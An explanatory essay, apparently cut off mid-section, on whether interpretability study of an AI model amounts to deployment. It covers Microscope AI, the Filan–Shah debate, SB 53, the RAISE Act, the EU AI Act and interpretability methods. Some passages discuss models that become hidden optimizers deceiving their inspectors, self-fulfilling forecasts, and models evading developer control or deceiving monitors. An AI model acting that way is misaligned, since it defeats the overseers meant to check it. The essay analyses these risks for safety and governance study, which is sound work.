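# Does running and probing an AI model for study amount to deploying it?

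## The microscope proposal and what it is meant to avoid

Microscope AI is a proposal in AI safety research for getting knowledge out of a powerful AI model without letting the model act. Developers would train the model to predict data. Researchers would then look inside it for what it had learned, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, wrote about it in 2019 and 2020.

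To find out what a model has learned, researchers usually run it. They feed it chosen inputs, record what happens inside, and try again with other inputs. A company that deploys a model, in the everyday sense of putting it to use, also runs it on inputs, though the exact meaning of "deployment" is in dispute. Whether studying a model this way amounts to deploying it depends on what running a model involves.

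### A model finishing a sentence

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units arranged in layers, with numbers passing from each layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network produces from a given input. People don't set the weights by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Once the weights are no longer being adjusted, the model is frozen.

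A language model is a network that has learned from large amounts of text. When someone gives it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then computes, layer by layer, a score for every token that might come next, and "Austin" scores highest. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass. Each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input, while the weights of a frozen model stay the same.

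A single forward pass produces scores for the next token. To generate longer text, a program picks a token from the scores, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. Repeating this process is called sampling, and a page of text takes many hundreds of passes.

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a model has learned and how it computes, from its weights and activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the Dallas sentence for exactly this purpose. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Olah was a co-author. They wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, reaches "Austin" by way of Texas or simply reproduces a sentence from its training data. Their tool re-expresses the activations as "features", patterns that often match a concept a person can name.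 Between the features for Dallas and those for saying "Austin" they found features for Texas. (They also found a shortcut running alongside that bypassed the Texas step, so the tidy story is only part of the truth.)

The tool works on an approximate copy of the model, so the researchers tested their findings on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Then they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They returned to the Dallas sentence and replaced the Texas features with the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

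That is good evidence for a real intermediate step. To get it, Lindsey and colleagues had to run the model a fair amount, with forward passes on two different sentences and then further passes with altered activations. The readout, meaning whatever a study records and shows to a person or passes to a program, included the model's own answers as well as the numbers inside it. Lindsey and colleagues regarded the effects on the model's outputs as their most important check.

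### Olah's idea

Hubinger (2019) set out the microscope idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's views, so readers should not rely too heavily on its wording.

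The post lists four ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance. Developers could inspect a model before deployment and discard it if it had learned something dangerous. They could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. They could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. These three all help people build an AI system that they will go on to use. Microscopes come last and differ from the others because inspecting the model is the whole purpose, and no working system need follow. Even a very thorough inspection before deployment raises no puzzle about whether it counts as deployment, because deployment is the next step anyway. The claim that a microscope is safe, however, depends on inspection being different from deployment.

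Olah complained that safety researchers had come to take agents for granted. Agents are AI systems that act in the world, and people build them because they seem more competitive. He proposed instead to train a predictive model on a body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and use the insights to inform people's own actions.

Hubinger uses Google Translate to explain the difference between an oracle and a microscope. Someone who types in a French sentence and reads the English is using the system as an oracle, which answers questions. A microscope would be an interface that showed all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, such as which words it treats as closely related or how it handles a construction that English lacks. A linguist could learn from that interface without wanting anything translated. Hubinger says the microscope's value lies in "our ability to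 look inside of it", rather than in its output as with an oracle.

In an essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah argues that people can learn about the world by looking inside a model. The essay compares a neural network to a telescope, which people look through mostly to learn about the stars, though they also learn something about the instrument. A network that predicts its data well has learned regularities in the data, so understanding the network helps a person understand the data.

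*Glyph* (2026) describes a current example from medicine, a system that draws concepts out of clinical data and tries to label them in terms people can understand. The researchers checked only concepts significantly associated with future disease, and counted a concept as interpretable if its label reached 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. Of the concepts from radiology reports, 88.6% passed. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations held up. The researchers point out that radiology reports are an easier case because they already describe the findings in words. A model had to run before there was anything to study, because the concepts come from embeddings, the strings of numbers that a model computes when it processes a text.

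### The two-step version

The following May Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, boiled the proposal down to a recipe:

1. Train a predictive model on the data that people want to understand, while using transparency tools (interpretability tools, in other words) to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use the same kind of tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

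"Optimization" here means searching through possibilities for whichever does best by some standard. A weather model that computes tomorrow's rainfall is predicting. A program that goes through ten thousand possible messages to find the one most likely to make a reader buy an umbrella is optimizing. Hubinger's fear is that training might produce a network that does the second kind of thing internally, with a standard of its own that nobody chose, and that such a network might then deceive the people inspecting it. Other proposals in the same paper try to make sure that any internal optimization serves the right goal. Microscope AI tries to have none, and the developers would halt training on seeing any. (When that check takes place, and what the model has to do for it, is a problem of its own.)

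Hubinger doubts that predicting and optimizing can be cleanly separated. Suppose the model has a good picture of the world and somebody asks it for the best action for a certain person in a certain situation. To answer correctly, the model probably has to run some sort of search over actions, even though the request looks like another prediction. He sees three possible solutions: ruling out such queries, making sure the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or finding some other way to make them safe. The safety of a microscope may therefore depend partly on what people ask of it after training.

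### What the proposal is meant to avoid

Most plainly, the microscope proposal avoids direct action. An agent might send an email, place an order or change a file, and each is a chance for a mistake or something worse. A microscope is not used for such tasks. Hubinger described it in 2019 as "a way of learning about the world without directly taking actions in it".

The proposal is also meant to avoid outputs that a model selects for their effects. This danger is easier to miss because it can arise in a system that only makes predictions. For example, publishing a model's forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on that bank. If training had favoured forecasts that bring about their own success, the model would be influencing events while appearing only to describe them. *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* therefore makes it part of the training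 goal that the model predict "without reasoning about the effects of its predictions on the world". *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reprints that paper's summary of the proposal.

Training may not achieve that goal. The summary relies on a bet that the simplest algorithm able to predict the data in a large network is a plain predictor that works with human concepts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued against this that, in the limit of perfect prediction, some of the best predictors would be deceptive optimizers. Because of this argument, Hubinger says that microscope AI probably fails in that limit. He adds that the limit is uncomputable, so it may not tell us much about any network someone could actually train.

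The proposal is also meant to avoid dependence on the model's own decisions. In the 2020 version, the model supplies knowledge and people decide what to do with it, so a bad inference has to get past a person before it does harm. The 2019 version is looser, letting the insights inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". If a program reads a model's internals and acts on them with nobody in between, it is unclear how much of this protection remains.

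### Olah's doubts about competitiveness

According to Hubinger, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, and he was mostly betting on the other three uses of interpretability. He still had some hope that machine learning researchers might turn away from agents and towards understanding their models. Failing that, a group of developers with very good tools and a long lead over its rivals might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time.

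The 2020 paper raises two worries about the proposal. The first is how much effort it would take to extract what a model has learned, which nobody knew in 2020, although training strong predictors already looked feasible. The effort still looks large. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they caution that even their successes capture a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The second worry is whether better-informed people are enough. Hubinger thinks they might be enough for jobs that consist of a few large decisions, such as running a company or directing research, but would not be for fine motor control or for large numbers of small decisions that are too expensive to hand to a person.

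These doubts matter for safety as well as economics. If a laboratory has paid for a powerful predictor and its interpretability team needs weeks to extract one answer, the laboratory will be tempted to get some answers in seconds by asking the model instead.

### What the proposal leaves open

Both of Hubinger's accounts place the value in looking inside the model, but neither limits how much researchers may run it to do so. The phrase "use transparency tools" covers both a person reading a file of weights on a computer that never runs the model and a team that puts a million prompts through the model and studies every reply.

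Olah's long-term hope is closer to the reading end. He pictured a reverse compilation that turns a network into code a person can understand, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel (the core of a large operating system) but faithful to the model. People could read that code with the model switched off. The Dallas experiment is much further from the reading end, and so would be any realistic study of Google Translate. A linguist who wanted to see how the system represents a French idiom would feed it sentences containing the idiom, and every complete run would produce an English translation whether she wanted one or not. The computation would be the same as for an ordinary user, though she would differ in what she records and what she does with it.

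The question of whether study amounts to deployment combines two questions, which can have different answers. One is whether the model can affect people or systems during the study, and the other is whether the study makes use of the model's ability.

A model can influence people even when nobody is using its output. A researcher who samples long arguments from a model only to see which features become active may still be persuaded by one of them. People can also use what a model has learned without being influenced by its output. Suppose a hospital's analysts work out from a frozen model's weights how it predicts a drug reaction, and doctors start prescribing by that rule. The hospital benefits from what the model learned, even if the analysts never ran it and nobody read its output.

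The Dallas study scores low on both counts, because the answers were mostly single words and the researchers already knew the capital of Texas. If they had asked the model a question whose answer nobody knew and kept every other step the same, the study would have scored higher on the second count.

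## What counts as deployment

In 2020, AI alignment researchers Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah argued about whether studying a network already counts as running it. Filan had outlined how understanding neural networks might stop developers from deploying dangerous ones. He wanted developers to work out, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought they should rely on facts available before the system ran, because a running system could already be dangerous.

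Shah pointed out that many interpretability techniques compute particular outputs of a network to understand it, and asked why that doesn't count as running the network. Filan answered that it does count if the network's outputs are related to actuators that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. An actuator is anything through which a model's output can change the world. Filan's examples were the ability to send things over the internet and a computer screen with a person watching it.

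The screen is a difficult example because researchers usually read their results on one. Filan accepted much of what this implies, calling interpretability techniques that compute outputs "suspect", though he thought they could be fine in some circumstances. For instance, somebody might build a sandbox, a computing environment that keeps a running model from affecting anything outside it, where the network's behaviour still showed whether it would cause a catastrophe in the real world.

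Shah had guessed that Filan meant to separate acting in the real world from running in simulation, on hypothetical inputs or in some other kind of confinement. He doubted that this gives a clear dividing line. His example was OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, where it is hard to say which uses counted as deployment. It trained mostly in simulation, but during training it also played several games against increasingly strong human players. Eventually OpenAI opened it to players across the internet in an event called Arena.

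Filan left open what counts as deployment. He said he was setting aside the problem of when a network gains access to dangerous actuators, and hoped somebody else would solve it. But he thought that before a system is first exposed to the real world, its developers should be able to tell that it won't cause a catastrophe. He thought a training scheme without this assurance would be irresponsible for any system capable of causing one.

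Shah added that deployment is a fairly crisp concept in AI governance, where it can mean the point at which a developer releases a system and other people start interacting with it in earnest. For OpenAI Five, that was the launch of Arena. He found the distinction much less crisp, and less relevant, for alignment. That seems right, because a regulator needs a date from which a duty applies, which a release provides, while an alignment researcher wants to know when a system can first do harm. That may be well before the release, and the ability to do harm may develop gradually.

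### Four criteria

At least four different criteria can lie behind the word "deployment":

- Any running: people deploy a model whenever they run it.
- Reach of the outputs: people deploy a model when they run it with its outputs connected to something that can change the world. This is Filan's criterion, except that he asked for actuators able to cause a catastrophe.
- Release to others: a developer deploys a model by letting outsiders use it. This is Shah's governance sense.
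- Purpose: people deploy a model when they put its abilities to work, and not when they are only finding out about it.

"Any running" can't be right, because training already runs the model on an enormous amount of text. Before the training algorithm can adjust the weights, it has to run the model on some text and see how far off the predictions were. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, of which two go on the forward pass and four on working out how to change the weights. The American laws discussed below apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that a model just at that threshold has a trillion weights and uses all of them on every token. Then the number of tokens it processed in training is roughly

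10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

or 17 trillion. (This is only an illustration. Many models use a fraction of their weights on each token, and some training has the model write text of its own.) An interpretability team that put a million prompts of a thousand tokens each through the finished model would add a billion tokens, about one part in 17,000 of what training had already done.

If running a model always counted as deploying it, the developer would deploy the model at the first training step, when its weights are still close to random and it can't do anything. A rule such as "inspect the model before you deploy it" would then require inspection before there was a trained model to inspect. Training can be dangerous too, and Shah remarked that most training methods involve the system acting, but developers can take precautions during training without calling it deployment. The criterion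 also misses the hospital whose analysts read a prescribing rule out of a frozen model's weights without running the model.

Filan's criterion looks more promising, because a model can in principle train without anyone reading its output. In practice, though, engineers watch a graph of the model's errors on a screen during training. If watching any screen is enough for deployment, then training counts, and so does almost every interpretability study, since someone nearly always looks at the results.

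The answer therefore depends on what "plausibly" means. The word "Sacramento" on a researcher's screen could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but fifty pages of argument from a model much cleverer than its readers might. On this looser reading, reach is a matter of degree and depends on how much passes from the model to the screen, how capable the model is and what the readers can do afterwards. This criterion is more sensible, but it is circular, because researchers need some idea of how dangerous the model is to judge whether a study is safe to run, and that may be what they were hoping to learn from the study.

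Filan also spoke of "outputs", but a study can instead record activations from halfway through the network. Though activations are not outputs in the narrow sense, they depend on the model just as outputs do, and researchers read them in the same way. If activations didn't count, a team could read every intermediate number in a forward pass and claim it had never run the model in the sense relevant to deployment. The criterion makes more sense if it applies to everything researchers read from the model, including activations.

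If deployment means release to others, outsiders can check whether it has happened, because there is a contract, a download page or a set of accounts, each with a date. But this definition excludes everything that happens inside the company. A developer whose whole staff relied on an unreleased model for their daily work would not have deployed it. Lending the same model to an outside auditor for an afternoon would count as deployment, unless the definition included an exception.

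Defining deployment by purpose matches ordinary speech best. We wouldn't say that a mechanic who runs an engine on a test bench is driving. Microscope AI is a hard case for this definition, though, because a linguist who examines Google Translate's internals to learn about French is both learning about the model and benefiting from its abilities. Purposes are also hard for outsiders to verify, and they can change after an interesting result. Finally, a model's influence on a reader doesn't depend on why the reader ran it.

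The table applies the criteria to five activities, with "reach" in its most literal sense.

| Activity | Any running | Reach of the outputs | Release to others | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with engineers watching the error graph | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Dallas study, by Anthropic's own researchers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff writing company software with an unreleased model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
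| A hospital prescribing by a rule that analysts read from the weights alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public release as a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reach criterion, taken literally, gives the same answer as "any running" in every row, which is a good reason to reject the literal reading. The hospital case counts as deployment only under the purpose criterion.

### California: release, with an exception

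Legislators in California and New York define deployment as release to others, with an exception that depends on the purpose of the release. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys such a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party the model for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment.

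On an ordinary reading, a company's own employees are not a third party, so if Anthropic had done the Dallas study on an unreleased frontier model, it would not have deployed the model under SB 53, regardless of how many prompts its researchers ran. An outside laboratory repeating the study would probably fall under the exception for evaluation, although studying how a model names capitals fits the word "evaluating" less well than a safety test does.

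A frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time the model becomes available. The report must include details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

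The definition of catastrophic risk covers much more than deployment. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

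SB 53 therefore distinguishes "use" from "deployment" and allows that a model could contribute to a catastrophe without anyone deploying it. By including "storage", the bill goes further than Filan did, since a file of weights on a disk has no outputs but someone could steal it and run it elsewhere. Even a purely static study, in which researchers read the weights and never run the model, requires somebody to store them.

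Another clause can apply during a study even if nobody has deployed the model. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens inside an evaluation designed to elicit it. For example, if researchers test whether a model will lie to its monitors and it does, the developer doesn't have to report the lie under this clause. But the exception doesn't seem to apply if the model deceives the same researchers while they are studying how it represents French idioms.

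### New York's change of definition

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, defined deployment more broadly. To deploy meant "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, except for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. Whether a use counted as deployment therefore depended on its purpose, for the developer's own staff as well as for outsiders.

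Under that wording, a safety team that searched its own company's model for signs of deception would be evaluating it, not deploying it. But a team that searched the same model for promising drug targets would, on a natural reading, be using it for something other than training, development or evaluation, and therefore deploying it, even if no outsider were involved. Microscope AI as Olah conceived it is much closer to the search for drug targets.

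Important requirements in the 2025 bill depended on what counted as deployment. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to have a written safety and security protocol and appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damages, through certain kinds of weapon or autonomous crime. A developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it. This limit might have mattered a great deal to anyone building a microscope, which is supposed to affect the world only through people.

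An amendment has since replaced this wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies the amendment as Senate Bill S8828. The bill's text on the New York State Senate website repeals the 2025 article and replaces it with a new one. The codified version, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), defines "deploy" in California's words, with the same exception for developing and evaluating, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

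The company that looks for drug targets inside its own unreleased model is therefore not deploying it under the law as enacted. It may still have duties, because a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The article does not define "operate". If the term covers running a model on company servers, New York comes close to the "any running" criterion for this one purpose, though the requirements are mild.

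### The European Union: markets, service and real-world tests

Duties under the EU's AI Act mostly begin when a provider places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Putting a system into service can include supplying it for the provider's own use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies and tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues on this basis that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally. It also argues that the Act can apply once people in the EU use an internal system's outputs. This second test is a kind of reach criterion, but it depends on where the outputs go, not on how much harm they could do there.

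The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the Act's two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. Apollo Research takes this to cover the whole period before any deployment, including experiments, pre-training and later improvements to the model. The European Commission describes the exclusion more loosely, as covering research, development and prototyping before release on the market. The difference matters for a model that a company uses heavily but never sells. Work on that model could stay outside the Act indefinitely if only release ends the exclusion, but not if putting the model into service internally also ends it. Apollo Research's interpretation is closer to the wording of the article.

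Article 2(6) has no time limit. It excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", that are specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A predictor that a laboratory trained only so that scientists could study its internals would clearly fit this description, but a commercial chatbot would not, even if scientists later studied it. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes clear that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them in research. The sole-purpose requirement is also strict. If doctors started treating patients based on what the scientists found inside their predictor, the developer might struggle to show that science was still its only purpose.

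The EU AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(8), does not cover real-world testing, so a provider can't avoid the Act by calling a live trial research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on AI in healthcare, notes that the Act has procedures for such tests but no general definition of "real-world conditions". The article gives the example of a hospital system in silent mode, which takes in live patient data but displays nothing to anyone. This may still count as real-world testing, because the hospital is trying the system out for its intended purpose. Technical checks in the same hospital that have no connection to the clinical purpose may remain part of development.

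Filan's criterion would give nearly the opposite result. With no screen or other actuator, the silent system can do little to anyone, so he presumably would not have worried about it. On the European reading, it may still count because of where the test takes place and its purpose. That makes some sense for a law that also protects people's rights, because patients might want a say in a trial on their data even if the results went straight into a locked file.

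### Biologists with a microscope

Suppose a company has an unreleased frontier model that has learned a lot about proteins. The company lets a group of university biologists send in protein sequences and get back activations, along with tools for interpreting them. The biologists never see text the model writes. They want to know which parts of a protein affect how it folds, not whether the model is safe or good at its job. The analysis below is a reading of the statutory texts, not a ruling by any court or agency.

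Under SB 53, the company has deployed the model if it has made it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. The biologists are a third party, and running the model on inputs they choose, for their own ends, looks like use. A lawyer for the company could argue that using a model means obtaining its ordinary outputs, and that looking at intermediate numbers is inspection. That argument has some merit, but copying and modification don't involve ordinary outputs either, so it would be a little odd to read "use" that narrowly.

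If the biologists are using the model, the exception probably doesn't apply, because it depends on the primary purpose of the use, and theirs is to learn biology. They may also discover something about the model, for instance that it knows more about toxins than anyone expected, but that wouldn't change their primary purpose. The better reading is that the company has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report by the time the biologists get access.

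Small changes to the arrangement alter the answer:

- If the company asks the same biologists to find out whether the model knows dangerous virology, they are evaluating it, and the company has not deployed it. The interface and even some of the protein sequences could be identical.
- If the company employs the biologists, there is no third party and no deployment.
- If the company's staff run the model and send the biologists a file of recorded activations, the company has arguably shared data and kept the model to itself.
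- If the company hands over the weights, it has plainly made the model available for copying, and only the purpose is left to argue about.
- If the model is already on public sale, the company should have published its report at launch, and the biologists' project adds little.

The biologists have no developer's duties in any of these versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York, and California's definition likewise covers only those who have trained a frontier model or started to.

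New York's enacted text gives the same result for the company. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models". It isn't obvious whether using a model to study protein folding counts as research regarding the model. The answer matters little here, because the biologists had no duties to begin with and the exemption doesn't cover the company.

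Under New York's 2025 wording, the company would have deployed the model even if the biologists had been its own employees, because the test was whether people were using the model's abilities. Under the enacted version, the answer depends mostly on who employs the people using the model.

In Europe, the answer depends on the model's history. If the company built it solely for science, Article 2(6) of the AI Act may exclude it altogether. If it is a general-purpose model still under development, the definition that Springlex (2024) reproduces leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. But giving outsiders access may itself put the model on the market, which the Act ties to supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An informal collaboration between scientists may not count as commercial, though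 a company that expected to earn money from the resulting drugs would have a weaker case for saying so.

Under these laws, the company's position depends on who has access, for what purpose and at what stage, not on how much the model could influence the biologists through the readout. An ordinary regulator probably can't check more than access, purpose and stage.

### Where internal deployment begins

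Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the organisation that developed it, without release to outsiders. SB 53 has no such term, and by its own definition of "deploy" the phrase is close to a contradiction. The law speaks of internal use instead. (Commentators use the phrase anyway: Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, write that a developer's framework must cover "internal deployments".)

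Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. New York's amended law contains matching duties.

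The law does require a review, but for extensive use, not for the first time somebody switches the model on. It sets no numerical threshold for "extensive". One could count tokens, staff or computing time, or ask whether the model has permission to change the company's code, and these tests would rank the same activities quite differently. A million interpretability prompts come to a billion tokens, which sounds extensive, but they might all be questions about state capitals. A single engineer who lets the model rewrite the company's security software would use far fewer tokens and take a much bigger risk.

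Each large developer has to define extensive use for itself, and its definition has legal force. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law lets a company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow what it has written. In New York, failing to comply with its own framework can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster put California's maximum at $1 million per violation. A broad definition would give a company more ways to violate its framework than a narrow one, which may tempt some developers to say as little as they can.

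Interpretability work could count as either internal use or exempt research, depending on the framework. If a framework treats any large volume of running as internal use, the safety team may need a review before it can do the inspection that the review depends on. Counting "any running" as deployment causes the same problem on a larger scale. If a framework exempts everything labeled "research", a team could extract commercially valuable knowledge from an unreleased model for months without triggering a review. A framework could avoid both problems by exempting study of the model until someone outside the study team starts to rely on its findings. The company would then have to track where the findings go, as well as who runs the model.

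## What interpretability methods do with a model

A company that exempted all "research" from its deployment reviews would exempt some very different activities. A program that records numbers while a model processes old newspaper articles is part of research, and so is an engineer who gives the model a computer and watches what happens. The table sorts the common methods by how far they run the model. "How far" doesn't mean the number of forward passes, since even a simple search can take thousands. It means how much of a deployed model's ordinary working the study reproduces. (Methods that read only the weights need no run at all, so the table leaves them out.)

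| Method | What goes in, and who chose it | Computation | Readout | Where the readout goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Existing text, which researchers picked in advance | One forward pass per text | Activations at chosen layers | A file |
| Training probes and sparse autoencoders | The recordings | None in the model, which can be off; a small separate network trains | Directions that stand for concepts | Researchers, and tools for later runs |
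| Searching for inputs that excite a feature | An input that a search program keeps changing | Repeated forward and backward passes | The most exciting input found | The next round of the search, then a researcher |
| Patching, ablating and steering | Researchers' prompts, plus altered activations | Forward passes with the alterations in place | Mostly changes in the model's output | Researchers or a scoring program |
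| Sampling text | A prompt, then the model's own tokens | One pass per new token | Text | Back into the model, and to readers |
| Questioning in conversation | A person's questions, which depend on earlier answers | Sampling | Answers | The person, who asks the next question |
| Giving the model tools | A task, then the results of the model's own actions | Sampling, plus whatever the tools do | Text, commands and their effects | The tools and anything connected to them |

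### Working from recordings

The simplest study starts with text people have already written. A computer runs one forward pass per text and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The activations for each token are a list of numbers, often thousands of them, written as h in the formulas below. The pass can stop at that layer, in which case the model produces no output.

Researchers often guess what a part of the network responds to by looking up the texts that activated it most. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review this method and most of the others in the table, and warn that this one can mislead. Researchers studying BERT, an older language model, found very different meanings for the same pattern of activations, depending on which dataset the example texts came from. A wrong guess is the main danger at this stage. The model has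 little chance to sway the researchers, because they are reading text that other people wrote.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from h whether some concept is present. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes Python code from JavaScript. They record activations on snippets of both, label each snippet, and fit

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of numbers with the same length as h. The product w · h multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the snippet is Python. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for Python and close to 0 for JavaScript. A cruder method skips the training and sets w to the average h over the Python snippets minus the average over the JavaScript ones. Either way, w is a direction in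 the space of activations that represents "Python".

A probe can detect information that the model contains but doesn't use. It also finds only concepts that someone has labeled, which limits its value when people study a model to learn things they don't already know.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. An autoencoder is a small network that converts h into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

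f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are the autoencoder's own weights. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the recordings:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries of f are features like those in the Dallas study, which used a tool from the same family.

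The model doesn't have to be running while the autoencoder is trained, but researchers have to run it again to test the autoencoder. One team fitted an autoencoder with 16 million features to GPT-4, then tested it by running GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. According to Sharkey and colleagues, GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the features had missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

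Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. Researchers who want to know how a model works in conversation therefore need recordings of conversations, which moves their work towards the lower rows of the table.

### Changing the input or the activations

Feature visualization makes an input to order. A program starts with an image x of random noise and measures how active the feature is, a(x). A backward pass works out how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that number. The program changes the pixels accordingly and repeats:

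x ← x + η · ∂[a(x) − λR(x)] / ∂x

The number η sets the size of each change, and R(x) penalizes unnatural images. A feature that responds to curves should yield a picture full of curves.

Researchers choose the target of this search but not the final image, because each new input depends on the model's activations in the previous round. This feedback loop is harmless enough when it produces pictures of curves. So far, it is also of limited use for safety checks. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which such searches struggled to find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model.

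Researchers can also change the activations in the middle of a forward pass:

- Patching replaces them with activations from a different input: h ← h′.
- Ablation removes a direction v of length one: h ← h − (v · h)v.
- Steering adds a direction with some strength α: h ← h + αv.

The Dallas study made such changes when it suppressed features and replaced the Texas features with California ones. Each test typically needs its own forward pass. Testing 16 million features one at a time on a single prompt would take 16 million passes, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

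Interventions provide evidence of cause and effect, which recordings can't. But that evidence is usually the model's output, produced from activations that might never occur when the model runs normally. Sharkey and colleagues caution that perturbing a model can elicit unusual behaviour. Strictly speaking, a steered model is a different system from the one the developer might later release, and it may be more dangerous.

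### Letting the model write

Once a model is sampling, its own output shapes its later computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this makes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They suppressed many of the concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, uses internally to work things out. Its performance on a set of maths problems suffered much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. They interpret this to mean that the model uses the written steps for work it would otherwise have to do in its activations.

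The text a model samples is both its output and an input to its later computation, so a study confined to single forward passes will miss reasoning that develops over a page of text. Reading that text is not enough either, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer.

In a conversation, the model's output also affects its later input through a person, who reads an answer, decides whether to believe it and chooses her next question because of it. The computation is still just sampling, with her questions added to the input, but she is using the model as an oracle, even if she asks only about the model itself. When the model has tools, a program carries out some of the output directly, so the model can have effects before anyone reads what it wrote.

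### One study, run by run

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic covered almost every row of the table in a single study. They were looking for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't.

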